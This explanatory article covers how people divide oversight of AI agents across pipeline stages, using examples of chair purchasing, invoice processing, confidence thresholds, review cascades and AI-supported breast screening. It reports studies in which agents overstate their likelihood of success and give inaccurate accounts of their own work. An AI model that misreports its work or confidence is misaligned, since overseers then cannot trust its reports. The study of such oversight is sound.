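# How people delegate decisions to AI agents and divide oversight across the stages of a pipeline

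## Delegation, oversight and the stages of an agent pipeline

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes in information, decides what to do next and does it, for instance by sending an email or filling in a form. Taking action separates it from a chatbot that only writes answers. People and companies now give agents whole multi-step tasks, and each time someone has to decide which steps the agent may take alone and which a person should check. Researchers who study how people work with machines faced the same question long before AI agents existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

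A pipeline is a task split into ordered stages, each of which works on the output of the one before. An agent buying office chairs for a company, for example, might gather quotes from suppliers, compare them, propose one supplier, place the order and later check what arrived. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, describe a pipeline for drawing up contracts that has a separate agent for each stage. One agent picks the template, the next adapts the clauses, another checks compliance and the last assesses the risk. The order matters for oversight because a mistake in one stage affects the stages after it. If the purchasing agent misses the cheapest supplier while gathering quotes, the company will overpay even if the comparison is flawless, and someone who reads only the comparison won't notice.

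Delegation means giving an agent the authority to carry out a task or make a decision within stated limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes it from dividing a task into parts, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, so somebody has to answer for the result. By that standard, "Order forty chairs from an approved supplier, for at most €8,000, by 1 March" is a better delegation than "order some chairs", since anyone can check the order against those terms. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and agents, adds that a team should write down every delegation and be able to take the work back easily, because organisations under pressure to produce tend to delegate more and more.

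### Four ways to involve a person

The easiest way to tell the common arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person goes to lunch.

Under monitoring with intervention, the agent decides and acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can stop or correct it. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, gives the example of a bank whose system blocks suspicious transactions by itself and whose analyst can review and reverse a block. This arrangement suits large volumes because nobody has to handle each case, but it depends on the person paying attention. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, describes a failure of this kind in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television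 show on her phone.

Approval reverses the default, because the agent prepares an action and then waits until a person or an automated check allows it. If the buyer is at lunch, no order goes out. Dumas and colleagues describe a private banking agent that produces investment recommendations, which a client executive must approve before they take effect. A missing reply is safer here, but waiting for approval takes time, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that confirming every action can cancel out the benefit of delegating. A small design choice can also turn approval into monitoring, as when the software places the order anyway after an hour without a reply.

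In option preparation, the agent drafts or narrows the choices and the person makes the decision. Nothing happens without the person here either, but they do more than approve. For example, the agent gives a buyer three suppliers, and the buyer picks one. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use a route planner to show how much difference this makes. If the planner offers a single route to accept or reject, the driver can only stop it from going ahead, which they call "trivial monitoring". If it offers several routes, the driver's choice determines the result ("endpoint action"). The driver and planner can also work out the trip together from the start, including when to travel and how many stops to make ("involved interaction").

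Their example also shows a limit on prepared options. Twenty yes-or-no questions about the journey can distinguish 2<sup>20</sup> combinations of answers, a little over a million. In principle the planner could skip the questions and list one option for each combination, but no driver could read a list that long. An agent that prepares options for a human therefore has to discard nearly all the possibilities before the person chooses from the rest.

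In triage and routing, an agent sorts a stream of cases, and the result determines whether a person reviews each case fully, lightly or not at all. In Dumas and colleagues' customer service example, an AI system answers simple inquiries, rule-based software works through billing disputes, and sensitive complaints go to people. Passing a case to a person in this way is called escalation. The route determines who decides a case and what happens if no person acts. The AI system still answers a simple inquiry, but a complaint waits in a queue until someone opens it.

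The sorting is the weak spot, because a case wrongly sent down the automatic route never reaches the person who might have spotted the mistake. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over control when it can't handle a case. A system can detect high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for deferring to anyone. One of the EDPS's examples is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which a British GP service used to advise patients. A 2018 report by the healthcare regulator described instances where it failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.

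The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are common in discussions of delegation and oversight. As the portal datos.gob.es uses them, a human in the loop validates or corrects what the system suggests before anything takes effect, which covers approval and option preparation. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, which is monitoring. Triage combines the two, since escalated cases have a human in the loop and the rest have at best a human on the loop. The portal also lists the human in command, who sets the system's purpose and limits and can suspend it, and the human out of the loop, who has no direct part in its operation.

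Sources define these terms differently. Chiodo and colleagues use "human in the loop" broadly, including for a person who can only press stop. A buyer who may accept or refuse one proposed supplier is in the loop under the Spanish definition, but Chiodo and colleagues would class the same buyer as a trivial monitor. It is therefore safer to ask what the person can change and what happens without them.

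### Where the stage-by-stage view comes from

Dividing oversight by stage is an older idea than AI agents. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They split a task into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and let each function have its own level of automation. A system can therefore be almost fully automatic in the first two functions and almost fully manual in the last two. The levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. Human oversight changes from approval to monitoring between two neighbouring levels in the middle. At the lower level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next level up, it goes ahead unless the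 human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

Buying the chairs fits this scheme fairly well. Collecting quotes is information gathering, comparing them is analysis, proposing a supplier is decision selection, and placing the order is action. The delivery check starts the cycle again, because the agent has to gather information about what arrived. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the choice of automation level was important because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a buyer who no longer phones suppliers also stops hearing which of them are in trouble.

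Models of this family have been less successful at predicting how well people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations. So the four functions are a good way to lay out a design, but they are weak grounds for claiming that one setting will produce fewer errors than another.

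Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the user's role instead of the task, using a request for a research report as their running example. An operator plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search queries and summarises documents on request. A collaborator edits a shared plan with the agent, splits the tasks and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives preferences and direction when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them, and can request changes but may be unable to take control. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. They treat the level of autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from the agent's ability, so even a very capable agent may have to ask before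 each step.

Their levels describe one relationship between a user and an agent, whereas the older model lets the arrangement vary within a task. A designer can combine the two. The buyer can be an observer while the agent gathers quotes and an approver when it places the order. None of the five roles corresponds to triage, because triage determines which role a person takes in each case.

Both schemes focus on what happens while the agent is running. Sheridan, who helped develop the four-function model, also described a supervisor's job that begins earlier, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to agents. The supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine (for an agent, by configuring and prompting it), monitors, intervenes where necessary and learns something for next time. The paper cautions that Sheridan had physical systems in mind, where success or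 failure is clear. It also argues that an agent needs explicit reasons for its task, in a form it can follow, whereas a human employee would have picked them up through conversation.

### What an allocation has to weigh

Some considerations concern the action itself, including how serious an error would be and whether it can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter limits on authority for irreversible actions, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an external email, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email. For the chairs, the need for a signature depends largely on the supplier's terms. The company hardly needs one for a standard model it can return within thirty days, but it does need one for forty chairs in a custom fabric.

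The others concern the agent and the reviewer, and have to be considered together. Suppose the agent gets 2 orders in 100 wrong and a wrong order costs €1,000. Without review, the company loses an average of €20 per order. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each order at €45 an hour, the review costs €7.50. That is worthwhile if she catches half the mistakes, which saves €10 per order, but not if she catches one in ten, which saves €2. (Much the same quantities determine where an automatic check should set its threshold.) A company that knows its agent's error rate but has never measured how many mistakes its reviewers catch can't work out whether the review is worth having.

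Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves, and expertise doesn't remove it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Explanations don't reliably prevent such errors either. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations that came with simple, easily read explanations made their choices less accurate.

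People can also rely on automation too little. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance on automation misuse and neglect of it disuse, and they trace disuse largely to false alarms. Designers often forget how rare the errors they want to detect are. For example, if 10 of 1,000 orders are wrong, an automatic check that catches 9 of them and wrongly stops one in ten of the sound orders will produce 99 false alarms and 9 real ones. A buyer who finds that eleven out of twelve warnings are groundless will soon stop reading them.

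Even an alert reviewer may lack the authority to act in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, and advisers had the formal right to override it. According to the EDPS, the advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Reviewers catch few additional errors when they have a right to override but little practical ability to use it.

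In practice, review time is often the first constraint a pipeline reaches. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can effectively manage, and ask how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. Reviewers tire, so the hundredth check of the day may be less useful than the first. A pipeline's oversight budget is the review time available for it. *HAIF* proposes that teams plan this time like any other work and record how long reviews take and how many faulty outputs they miss.

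People may also want to keep decisions that are matters of taste, even if the agent would do fine. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about 45 uses of agents. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional work, and those who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. In their written answers, they often favoured letting the agent do much of the work while a person kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. These are stated preferences about described scenarios, so they are weak evidence of what people will do in practice.

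### The patterns applied to the chairs

For the company with forty chairs to buy, a reasonable allocation might look like this.

| Stage | Arrangement | If the buyer does nothing | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gather quotes | Monitoring | The agent keeps collecting | Easy to redo |
| Compare quotes | Triage: unclear terms go to the buyer | Clear quotes go through, unclear ones wait | Prices are easy to check, contract terms less so |
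| Propose a supplier | Option preparation: three offers | The choice stays open | Comfort and looks are matters of taste |
| Place the order | Approval | No order goes out | Hard to undo |
| Check the delivery | Triage: mismatches go to the buyer | Matching deliveries close, mismatches stay open | Most deliveries are fine |

The buyer checks two consecutive stages here, the proposal and the order, and the second check may be unnecessary. After she has picked a supplier, the approval only has to confirm that the order matches her choice in price and quantity. Software can do that, and her time is better spent on the first row, where a missing supplier would otherwise go unnoticed. She could read a list of the suppliers the agent contacted, including those that never answered, in a minute.

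The delivery check has its own problem because the agent that placed the order also reports on how it went. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users currently have to rely on an agent's own report, which may be inaccurate, or dig through the record of its actions. When the order is for chairs, it is easier to have someone in the warehouse count them.

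## An invoice workflow: confidence gates between stages

The order for forty chairs will produce an invoice, and someone has to enter it in the books. Many people now build software for jobs like this in n8n, an open-source tool in which they connect boxes, called nodes, on a screen. One node might read an email, the next might pass its text to a language model, and a third might post the result in a chat channel. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analyses 6,003 of these workflows and describes in detail one that tracks invoices. That workflow has gates between its stages. These checks let work pass, send it back or escalate it to a person.

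### From the scan to the database

Suppose the invoice is for forty chairs at €187 each, or €7,480. An employee starts the workflow by uploading the file to Slack, a workplace messaging app. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the page into text. Claude, Anthropic's language model, picks out fields such as the supplier, the total and the amount still due. Claude works only from the OCR text, so if the OCR misreads €7,480 as €1,480, Claude can copy the total exactly as it appears in the text and still return the wrong amount.

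The first gate repairs the format. Ordinary code strips stray marks from Claude's answer, finds the block of labelled data inside it and puts the numbers into a standard form. This catches answers that the next program couldn't read, but not the misread total, because 1,480 is a correctly formatted number.

The next stage checks for duplicates. It catches an invoice that someone has attached twice, but may miss it if the OCR has garbled the invoice number on one of the copies. Wrongly marking a genuine invoice as a duplicate is worse, because the workflow sends some duplicates straight to an archive, and the invoice could go unpaid without anyone having looked at it.

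The workflow then compares the invoice with the records in Notion, an app the company uses here as its database. According to the template's page, Han's *Automated Invoice Payment Tracking with OCR, Claude AI, Slack & Notion DB*, it searches first by invoice number, with supplier and currency optional, and falls back on the total and the dates. This catches an invoice that is already on file and can connect a receipt to the bill it settles. The fallback could match the wrong invoice if a supplier charges the same amount every month. A new invoice has no earlier record to check it against, so the match can't reveal that its total is wrong.

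If the comparison gives a clear result, the workflow adds the invoice to the database. If the result is ambiguous, the workflow posts a message in Slack and waits for a person to approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it. This is the only gate where somebody might open the original page and notice the real total. The chair invoice has tidy fields, a new number and no conflicting record, so the workflow skips this gate and files it as an unpaid bill for €1,480.

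Tang and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that the checks look for malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous output, but none fully compares the extracted data with the invoice. Here, multiplying forty by €187 would have been enough to catch the error.

### How often a person stands in between

The invoice workflow is fairly careful compared with similar workflows. Tang and colleagues collected public templates from n8n's library, kept those that contained a language model and some working logic, and removed duplicates. Each template is a file that lists the nodes and their connections, so their software could start at every language model node, follow the connections for up to six steps, and record what lay between the model and any outside service, such as email, a messaging app or a database.

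In about two-thirds of the workflows, model output could reach an outside service without a person approving it. It could do so directly in 26.5% of workflows, and after passing through some logic, such as a branch or a format check, in another 41.8%. Only 167 workflows, or 2.8%, had a detectable human step before an outside action. In the rest, the software found no path to an outside service or no model node it could trace.

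The 41.8% figure offers little reassurance, because a node that chooses between Slack and email counts as logic just as a node that checks a total does. The count of human steps has errors in both directions. The criterion was lenient, since a workflow qualified if only one of its paths had an approval step. But the software accepted only explicit evidence, such as the phrase "wait for approval", and may have missed approvals built in other ways. A manual check of 200 workflows supported the classification.

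The bigger limitation is that the sample consists of public templates, which are often tutorials or demonstrations. A company that adopts one may add its own approval step. The files also show only how people designed a workflow, not what happened when it ran. The figures are still useful as a description of what people publish for others to copy, because a beginner who copies a template will usually get one without a human step.

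Automatic error handling doesn't fill the gap. Tang and colleagues found it in 1,829 workflows but could connect it to a language model's output in only 684. Most of it consisted of settings to retry or continue after a failure. These help when a service is down, but a wrong invoice total doesn't trigger them because it doesn't cause a failure.

### When a review pays for itself

The invoice workflow escalates a case when the records are ambiguous. A confidence gate instead uses a score for how likely the output is to be right, and sends everything that scores below a threshold to a person. The threshold follows from the same quantities that determined whether the chair orders were worth reviewing.

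Let *p* be the probability that the output is right, *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches, *r* the cost of one review and *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Without a review, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With one, the company pays *r* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, for a total of *r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. The review is worthwhile when the loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

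(1 − *p*)*dL* > *r*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *r*/(*dL*).

Suppose an uncaught error costs €400, a review costs €4, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. Then *dL* is €320, and the threshold is 1 − 4/320 = 0.9875. Any invoice with less than a 98.75% chance of being right should go to a person.

Suppose the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, a rate measured for people answering permission prompts in the coding tool Claude Code. The threshold drops to 1 − 4/54.4, or about 0.926. Fewer invoices are then worth reviewing, even though the reviewer misses more errors, because each review still costs €4 but prevents less loss. On an invoice with a 95% chance of being right, the expected loss is €20. The good reviewer prevents €16 of it, while the weak one prevents only €2.72, less than the cost of the review. A reviewer who catches 1% of errors or fewer isn't worth €4 on any invoice. The company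 would do better to spend the money on improving the reviews, for example by showing the reviewer the original page next to the extracted total.

The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output and that every error costs the same. The second assumption is easy to relax by setting a different threshold for each size of invoice. For example, if an error on a small invoice costs €40 instead of €400, the good reviewer's threshold falls to 0.875.

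This calculation closely resembles a rule that Chow published in 1970 for systems that classify things, such as printed characters. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the modern form of the rule, which assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a fixed loss λ, less than one half, to declining to answer. The system should decline whenever the probability of its best answer is below 1 − λ. For the invoices, λ is 4/400, so the threshold is 0.99. This is slightly higher than 0.9875 because Chow's rule uses the same loss for declining whoever handles the case afterwards, which in the invoice example amounts to assuming that the reviewer catches every error.

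Learning to defer takes the reviewer into account. It trains the model and the routing rule together, on cases where both the model's and the person's answers are known. The best rule then passes a case on when the model's expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. A single confidence threshold would treat crumpled receipts and 300-line telephone bills alike if the model had a 95% chance of being right on both. But a person holding the paper might catch 80% of the errors on receipts and only 10% on telephone bills. If an error costs €400, reviewing a receipt then saves €16 on average and reviewing a telephone bill saves €2. At €4 per review, only the receipts are worth reviewing.

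Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that several common ways of training such a rule from confidence scores can miss the best combination of model and routing rule, even with unlimited data. They fixed this by making "pass it to the person" one of the answers the system can learn to give. Their method needs a record of the reviewers' decisions, which a company that has never measured its reviewers won't have.

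Neither rule was designed for an agent that takes a series of actions. Lin and colleagues point out that two tasks can be equally likely to fail and still differ in how much an intervention would help, because one mistake is easier to reverse. They recommend estimating how much an intervention would improve the outcome. Correcting the wrong total takes a minute while it is still in Notion, but much longer after someone has paid €1,480 and the supplier has begun to chase the remaining €6,000. The best place for a time-consuming review is therefore just before the payment.

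### Small errors across five stages

So far *p* has described a single output, but the invoice goes through five stages: OCR, extraction, format repair, the duplicate check and the database match. If each stage is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 90%. Nearly one invoice in ten then has an error, even though each stage makes an error on only one in fifty.

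Independence is a strong assumption. A smudged scan can cause the OCR to misread the invoice number, and the misread number can then defeat both the duplicate check and the match. When errors cluster on the same invoices like this, more of the other invoices are entirely correct. For two stages with success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the chance that both succeed is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)),

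where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With two stages at 98%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the result from 96% to 97%. If all five stages failed on exactly the same invoices, the workflow would be right 98% of the time. If no two stages ever failed on the same invoice, it would be right 90% of the time, which is barely worse than independence.

Lin and colleagues looked for this effect in practice. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, a step was more likely to succeed if the earlier ones had, and multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the reliability of the two models tested. The evidence was much weaker in chains of linked questions, where one of four conditions showed a small positive correlation.

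Multiplying stage accuracies also assumes that no mistake is corrected later. If a final check repairs half of the faulty invoices, the 90% becomes 95%. Agents often retry a failed step or change their plan, so the product can underestimate their accuracy.

Scoring confidence in the finished invoice as a whole, and checking those scores against what turned out to be true, is safer than asking the agent for its confidence at every stage and multiplying the answers. Overconfidence at each stage makes the product too high, while errors that cluster in the same invoices make it too low, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

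### How well agents predict their own success

Everything above treats *p* as known. In practice, the model itself often supplies it, and the measurements from 2026 are discouraging.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. After each task, another agent running on the same model inspected the code and estimated the probability that it was right. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, but the estimates for its work averaged 73%. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22%, with an average estimate of 77%, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 27%, with an average estimate of 61%. Estimates made before the work began were lower for GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, though still too high. Gemini's rose to an average of 99%, so a gate at 0.9875 would have let much of its work through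 without review.

Newer models have replaced those three, but the pattern has turned up in very different settings since:

- In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances on tasks in a computer's command line before starting them. All were overconfident, by between 13 and 41 percentage points, and the small models were worse than the large one.
- *Last Step Matters* (2026) covers long tasks. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77% and the actual success rate 31%. By the end, confidence had dropped to 65%, which was better but still far too high.
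- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, and it settled 10%.

The mathematics result is better than it looks. Solving even a tenth of a list of open research problems is remarkable, and a model that picks problems by its estimated chance of solving them will tend to pick ones where that estimate is too high. The model also usually gave higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve.

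A confidence score can be wrong in two ways that matter for a gate. It can be badly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how often the outputs are right. This is fairly easy to fix. If outputs with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, the gate can treat 90% as 60%. The score can also fail to separate good outputs from bad ones, and rescaling doesn't help if right and wrong outputs get the same scores. For example, a model that always gave its average success rate would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone decide which invoices to review.

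AUROC, the usual measure of separation, is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the programming experiment, the reviews of finished code had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, which is close to guessing. Estimates made before the work did slightly better for all three models, despite using less information, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer.

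In another test, telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs roughly doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task, and brought the estimates closer to the truth. But with GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered the scores of good and bad code by almost the same amount, so the agent was no better at telling them apart. Rescaling the original scores against known results would have fixed the calibration more cheaply and far more completely. For the other two models, the instruction lowered the scores of bad code more than those of good code, but the difference could have been due to chance.

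*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) helps show whether an outside check would do better than the agent's own report. It compared four sources of confidence on three sets of agent tasks: simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), errands across simulated apps (AppWorld) and real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). These are the AUROC scores, averaged over the four models tested.

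| Source of the confidence score | ScienceWorld | AppWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own report | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| A second call to the same model, as judge | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| A separately trained verifier | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| The agent's graded track record | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Asking the same model again added almost nothing. Using the agent's track record worked best, most clearly on AppWorld, where failed tasks often look like successful ones. The system finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the agent reported similar confidence and counts how many succeeded. It then shows the agent that record, asks for a revised estimate and averages the two numbers. With Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, setting aside the tenth of tasks with the lowest confidence scores raised the success rate on the rest from 80.5% to 89.2%.

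The grades in the record have to come from a source other than the agent. Zhang and colleagues found that an independent judge who was right only 91% of the time still preserved most of the benefit. When the agent graded its own past work, the record became worse than one with no grades, because the agent misgraded the cases in which it had been confident and wrong. The monthly reconciliation, in which an accounts department compares its books with bank and supplier statements, is a good independent source of grades.

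Training can make an agent's reported confidence more accurate, within limits. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when its confidence matches the result. The agent learned which tasks it tended to fail, but not which of its attempts at a task had gone wrong. With invoices, it would learn to be less confident about handwritten receipts in general, but not to notice when it had recorded the wrong total from one. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), signals from inside the model predicted success better than output probabilities did in all nine combinations of model and task, but a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see those signals.

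Confidence gates look more practical for reading fields from a document than for fixing software, which is a much broader job. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a system that reads each document twice, once looking for each field in turn and once scanning the whole page for candidate values. A classifier then combines the disagreements between the two readings with other evidence, such as image quality and page layout. In the highest confidence band, 99.1% of the fields were right, compared with about 73% overall.

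*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) shows how to choose a confidence threshold for invoice fields without assuming the scores are accurate. The company picks an acceptable error rate, and the method uses a separate set of documents with known answers to find a threshold that keeps errors among the accepted fields below that rate. The remaining fields go to a person. The guarantee is statistical and only applies to invoices similar to those documents, so it may not hold for a new supplier with an unusual layout.

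### A cheap screener before a costly reviewer

A company may also use cascaded review, in which a cheap screener checks every output and forwards only the doubtful ones to a slower, more expensive reviewer. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for teams of AI agents. Its screener, Jev, is a small model that can choose between given options but can't write text. Work that Jev passes moves on, while a full language model re-examines anything Jev flags and either accepts it or explains what needs fixing.

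The savings depend on how much the screener forwards. Suppose a share π of the outputs is faulty, and the screener flags a share *h* of the faulty ones and a share *f* of the sound ones. It then forwards a share *e* = π*h* + (1 − π)*f* of all outputs, and the rest skip full review. The cascade is therefore cheaper than fully reviewing every output when screening an output costs less than (1 − *e*) times the price of a full review. The danger is the faulty outputs that the screener passes, a share π(1 − *h*) of the total, because the costly reviewer never sees them.

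Wang and colleagues planted errors in the work of agents solving mathematics problems. Jev flagged 95.3% of the corrupted cases, almost as many as a full language model used as the judge (96.7%), and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean ones. A small general-purpose model used as the screener raised no false alarms but caught only 61.3% of the corrupted cases.

To apply such rates to the invoice workflow, suppose 5% of the invoices are wrong, screening costs €0.10, and the human reviewer still costs €4 and catches 80% of the errors that reach her.

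| Arrangement | Share a person reviews | Cost of checks per invoice | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0% | €0 | €20.00 | €20.00 |
| Review everything | 100% | €4.00 | €4.00 | €8.00 |
| Screener with Jev's rates | 8.6% | €0.44 | €4.75 | €5.19 |
| Screener with the small model's rates | 3.1% | €0.22 | €10.19 | €10.41 |

Of the three arrangements that check any invoices, the small model's spends the least on checking, but its total cost to the company is higher than that of reviewing every invoice. Someone who judged screeners by how few invoices they sent to staff would choose it. With Jev's rates, about 56% of the flagged invoices are wrong, so the reviewer has good reason to take them seriously. The invoices that pass have a 99.7% chance of being right, which is above the 0.9875 threshold, so the company is right not to review them.

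These rates may overstate how well the screener works, because planted errors could be easier to spot than the ones agents make naturally. The experiment also can't show how common natural errors are. Wang and colleagues note that the share of faulty work has to come from records of ordinary use. An accounts department could estimate that share, and how often the screener misses errors, by having someone check a small random sample of the invoices that passed.

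The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches errors forwarded by the screener as reliably as any others, and it leaves out errors that both would miss. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, argue that adding more reviewing agents can't eliminate the risk when they all work from the same incomplete material. A second model that reads the OCR text of the chair invoice will find a total of €1,480, just as Claude did. Catching the mistake requires looking at the page again or multiplying forty by €187.

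## Breast cancer screening: triage and routing by risk score

Breast cancer screening has better evidence than the invoice calculation, which relied on planted errors and a guess about how many mistakes the reviewer would catch. In the largest studies of this kind of routing, researchers used machine scores to direct the attention of working radiologists, and one trial followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds that the evidence that AI helps doctors detect things in images is strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy.

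The software in these studies is a classifier, not an agent. It scores mammograms (breast X-rays) by how suspicious they look. It can't order a test or write to a patient, so the outcome depends almost entirely on who looks at which scan and what they see.

### Two readers for every scan

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every scan independently. If they disagree, or if either sees something suspicious, the case usually goes to a joint discussion or to a third reader who arbitrates. The clinic recalls the woman for more tests only after this step. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that for every 1,000 women screened in Norway in 2024, radiologists made 2,000 readings, discussed 72 cases, recalled 32 women and found about 6 cancers. The median reading took 25 seconds.

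Second readers therefore spend nearly all their time on scans of healthy women, even though breast radiologists are scarce. A score that predicted which scans contained cancer would let a programme reserve second readers for those scans.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective study from 2023, shows how far such a score can be trusted. The software scored old scans from 1 to 10, and 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening were in scans that scored 10. The score was much less reliable for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Only 40% of these scored 10, and 24% scored 5 or less. If radiologists had skipped the scans that scored 1 to 5, they would have had 54% fewer examinations to read and would have missed 1.6% of the cancers found at screening. They had already missed the interval cancers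 in that group, but skipping the scans would have removed another chance to find them.

### One reader or two in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial made a more cautious change. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

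The scale was meant to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but only 7.2% got a 10. Reading those scans twice and the rest once would average 1.07 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 46%, compared with the measured reduction of 44.2%.

The score also influenced how the radiologists read the scans. They could see it from the start, and for scores of 8 and above the software could mark suspicious areas on the image. Those marks stayed hidden until the end of the reading so that the radiologist would first examine the scan without them. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to bias the readers in a useful way. Knowing that cancer is rare among low-scoring scans and common among high-scoring ones should lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms in the first group and overlook less in the second. Because the radiologists saw the scores and marks, the benefit of the routing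 can't be separated from the benefit of that information.

The radiologists still used their own judgment. The software flagged about 1% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled 38.9% of them.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results after two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the earlier figures and the interval cancer counts that Lund University published in *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

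| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that screening caught, out of all those found at screening or in the interval afterwards. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the clinic didn't recall.

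### Why the interval cancers show non-inferiority

The main outcome in MASAI was the rate of interval cancers. The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests only whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of double reading.

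The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.2, so the method passed. But the interval also contains 1, which would mean no difference, and the p-value was 0.41. The data are consistent with anything from a true reduction of about a third to an increase of 18%, or roughly three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. The result is this uncertain, even with more than 100,000 women in the trial, because only 175 of them had an interval cancer.

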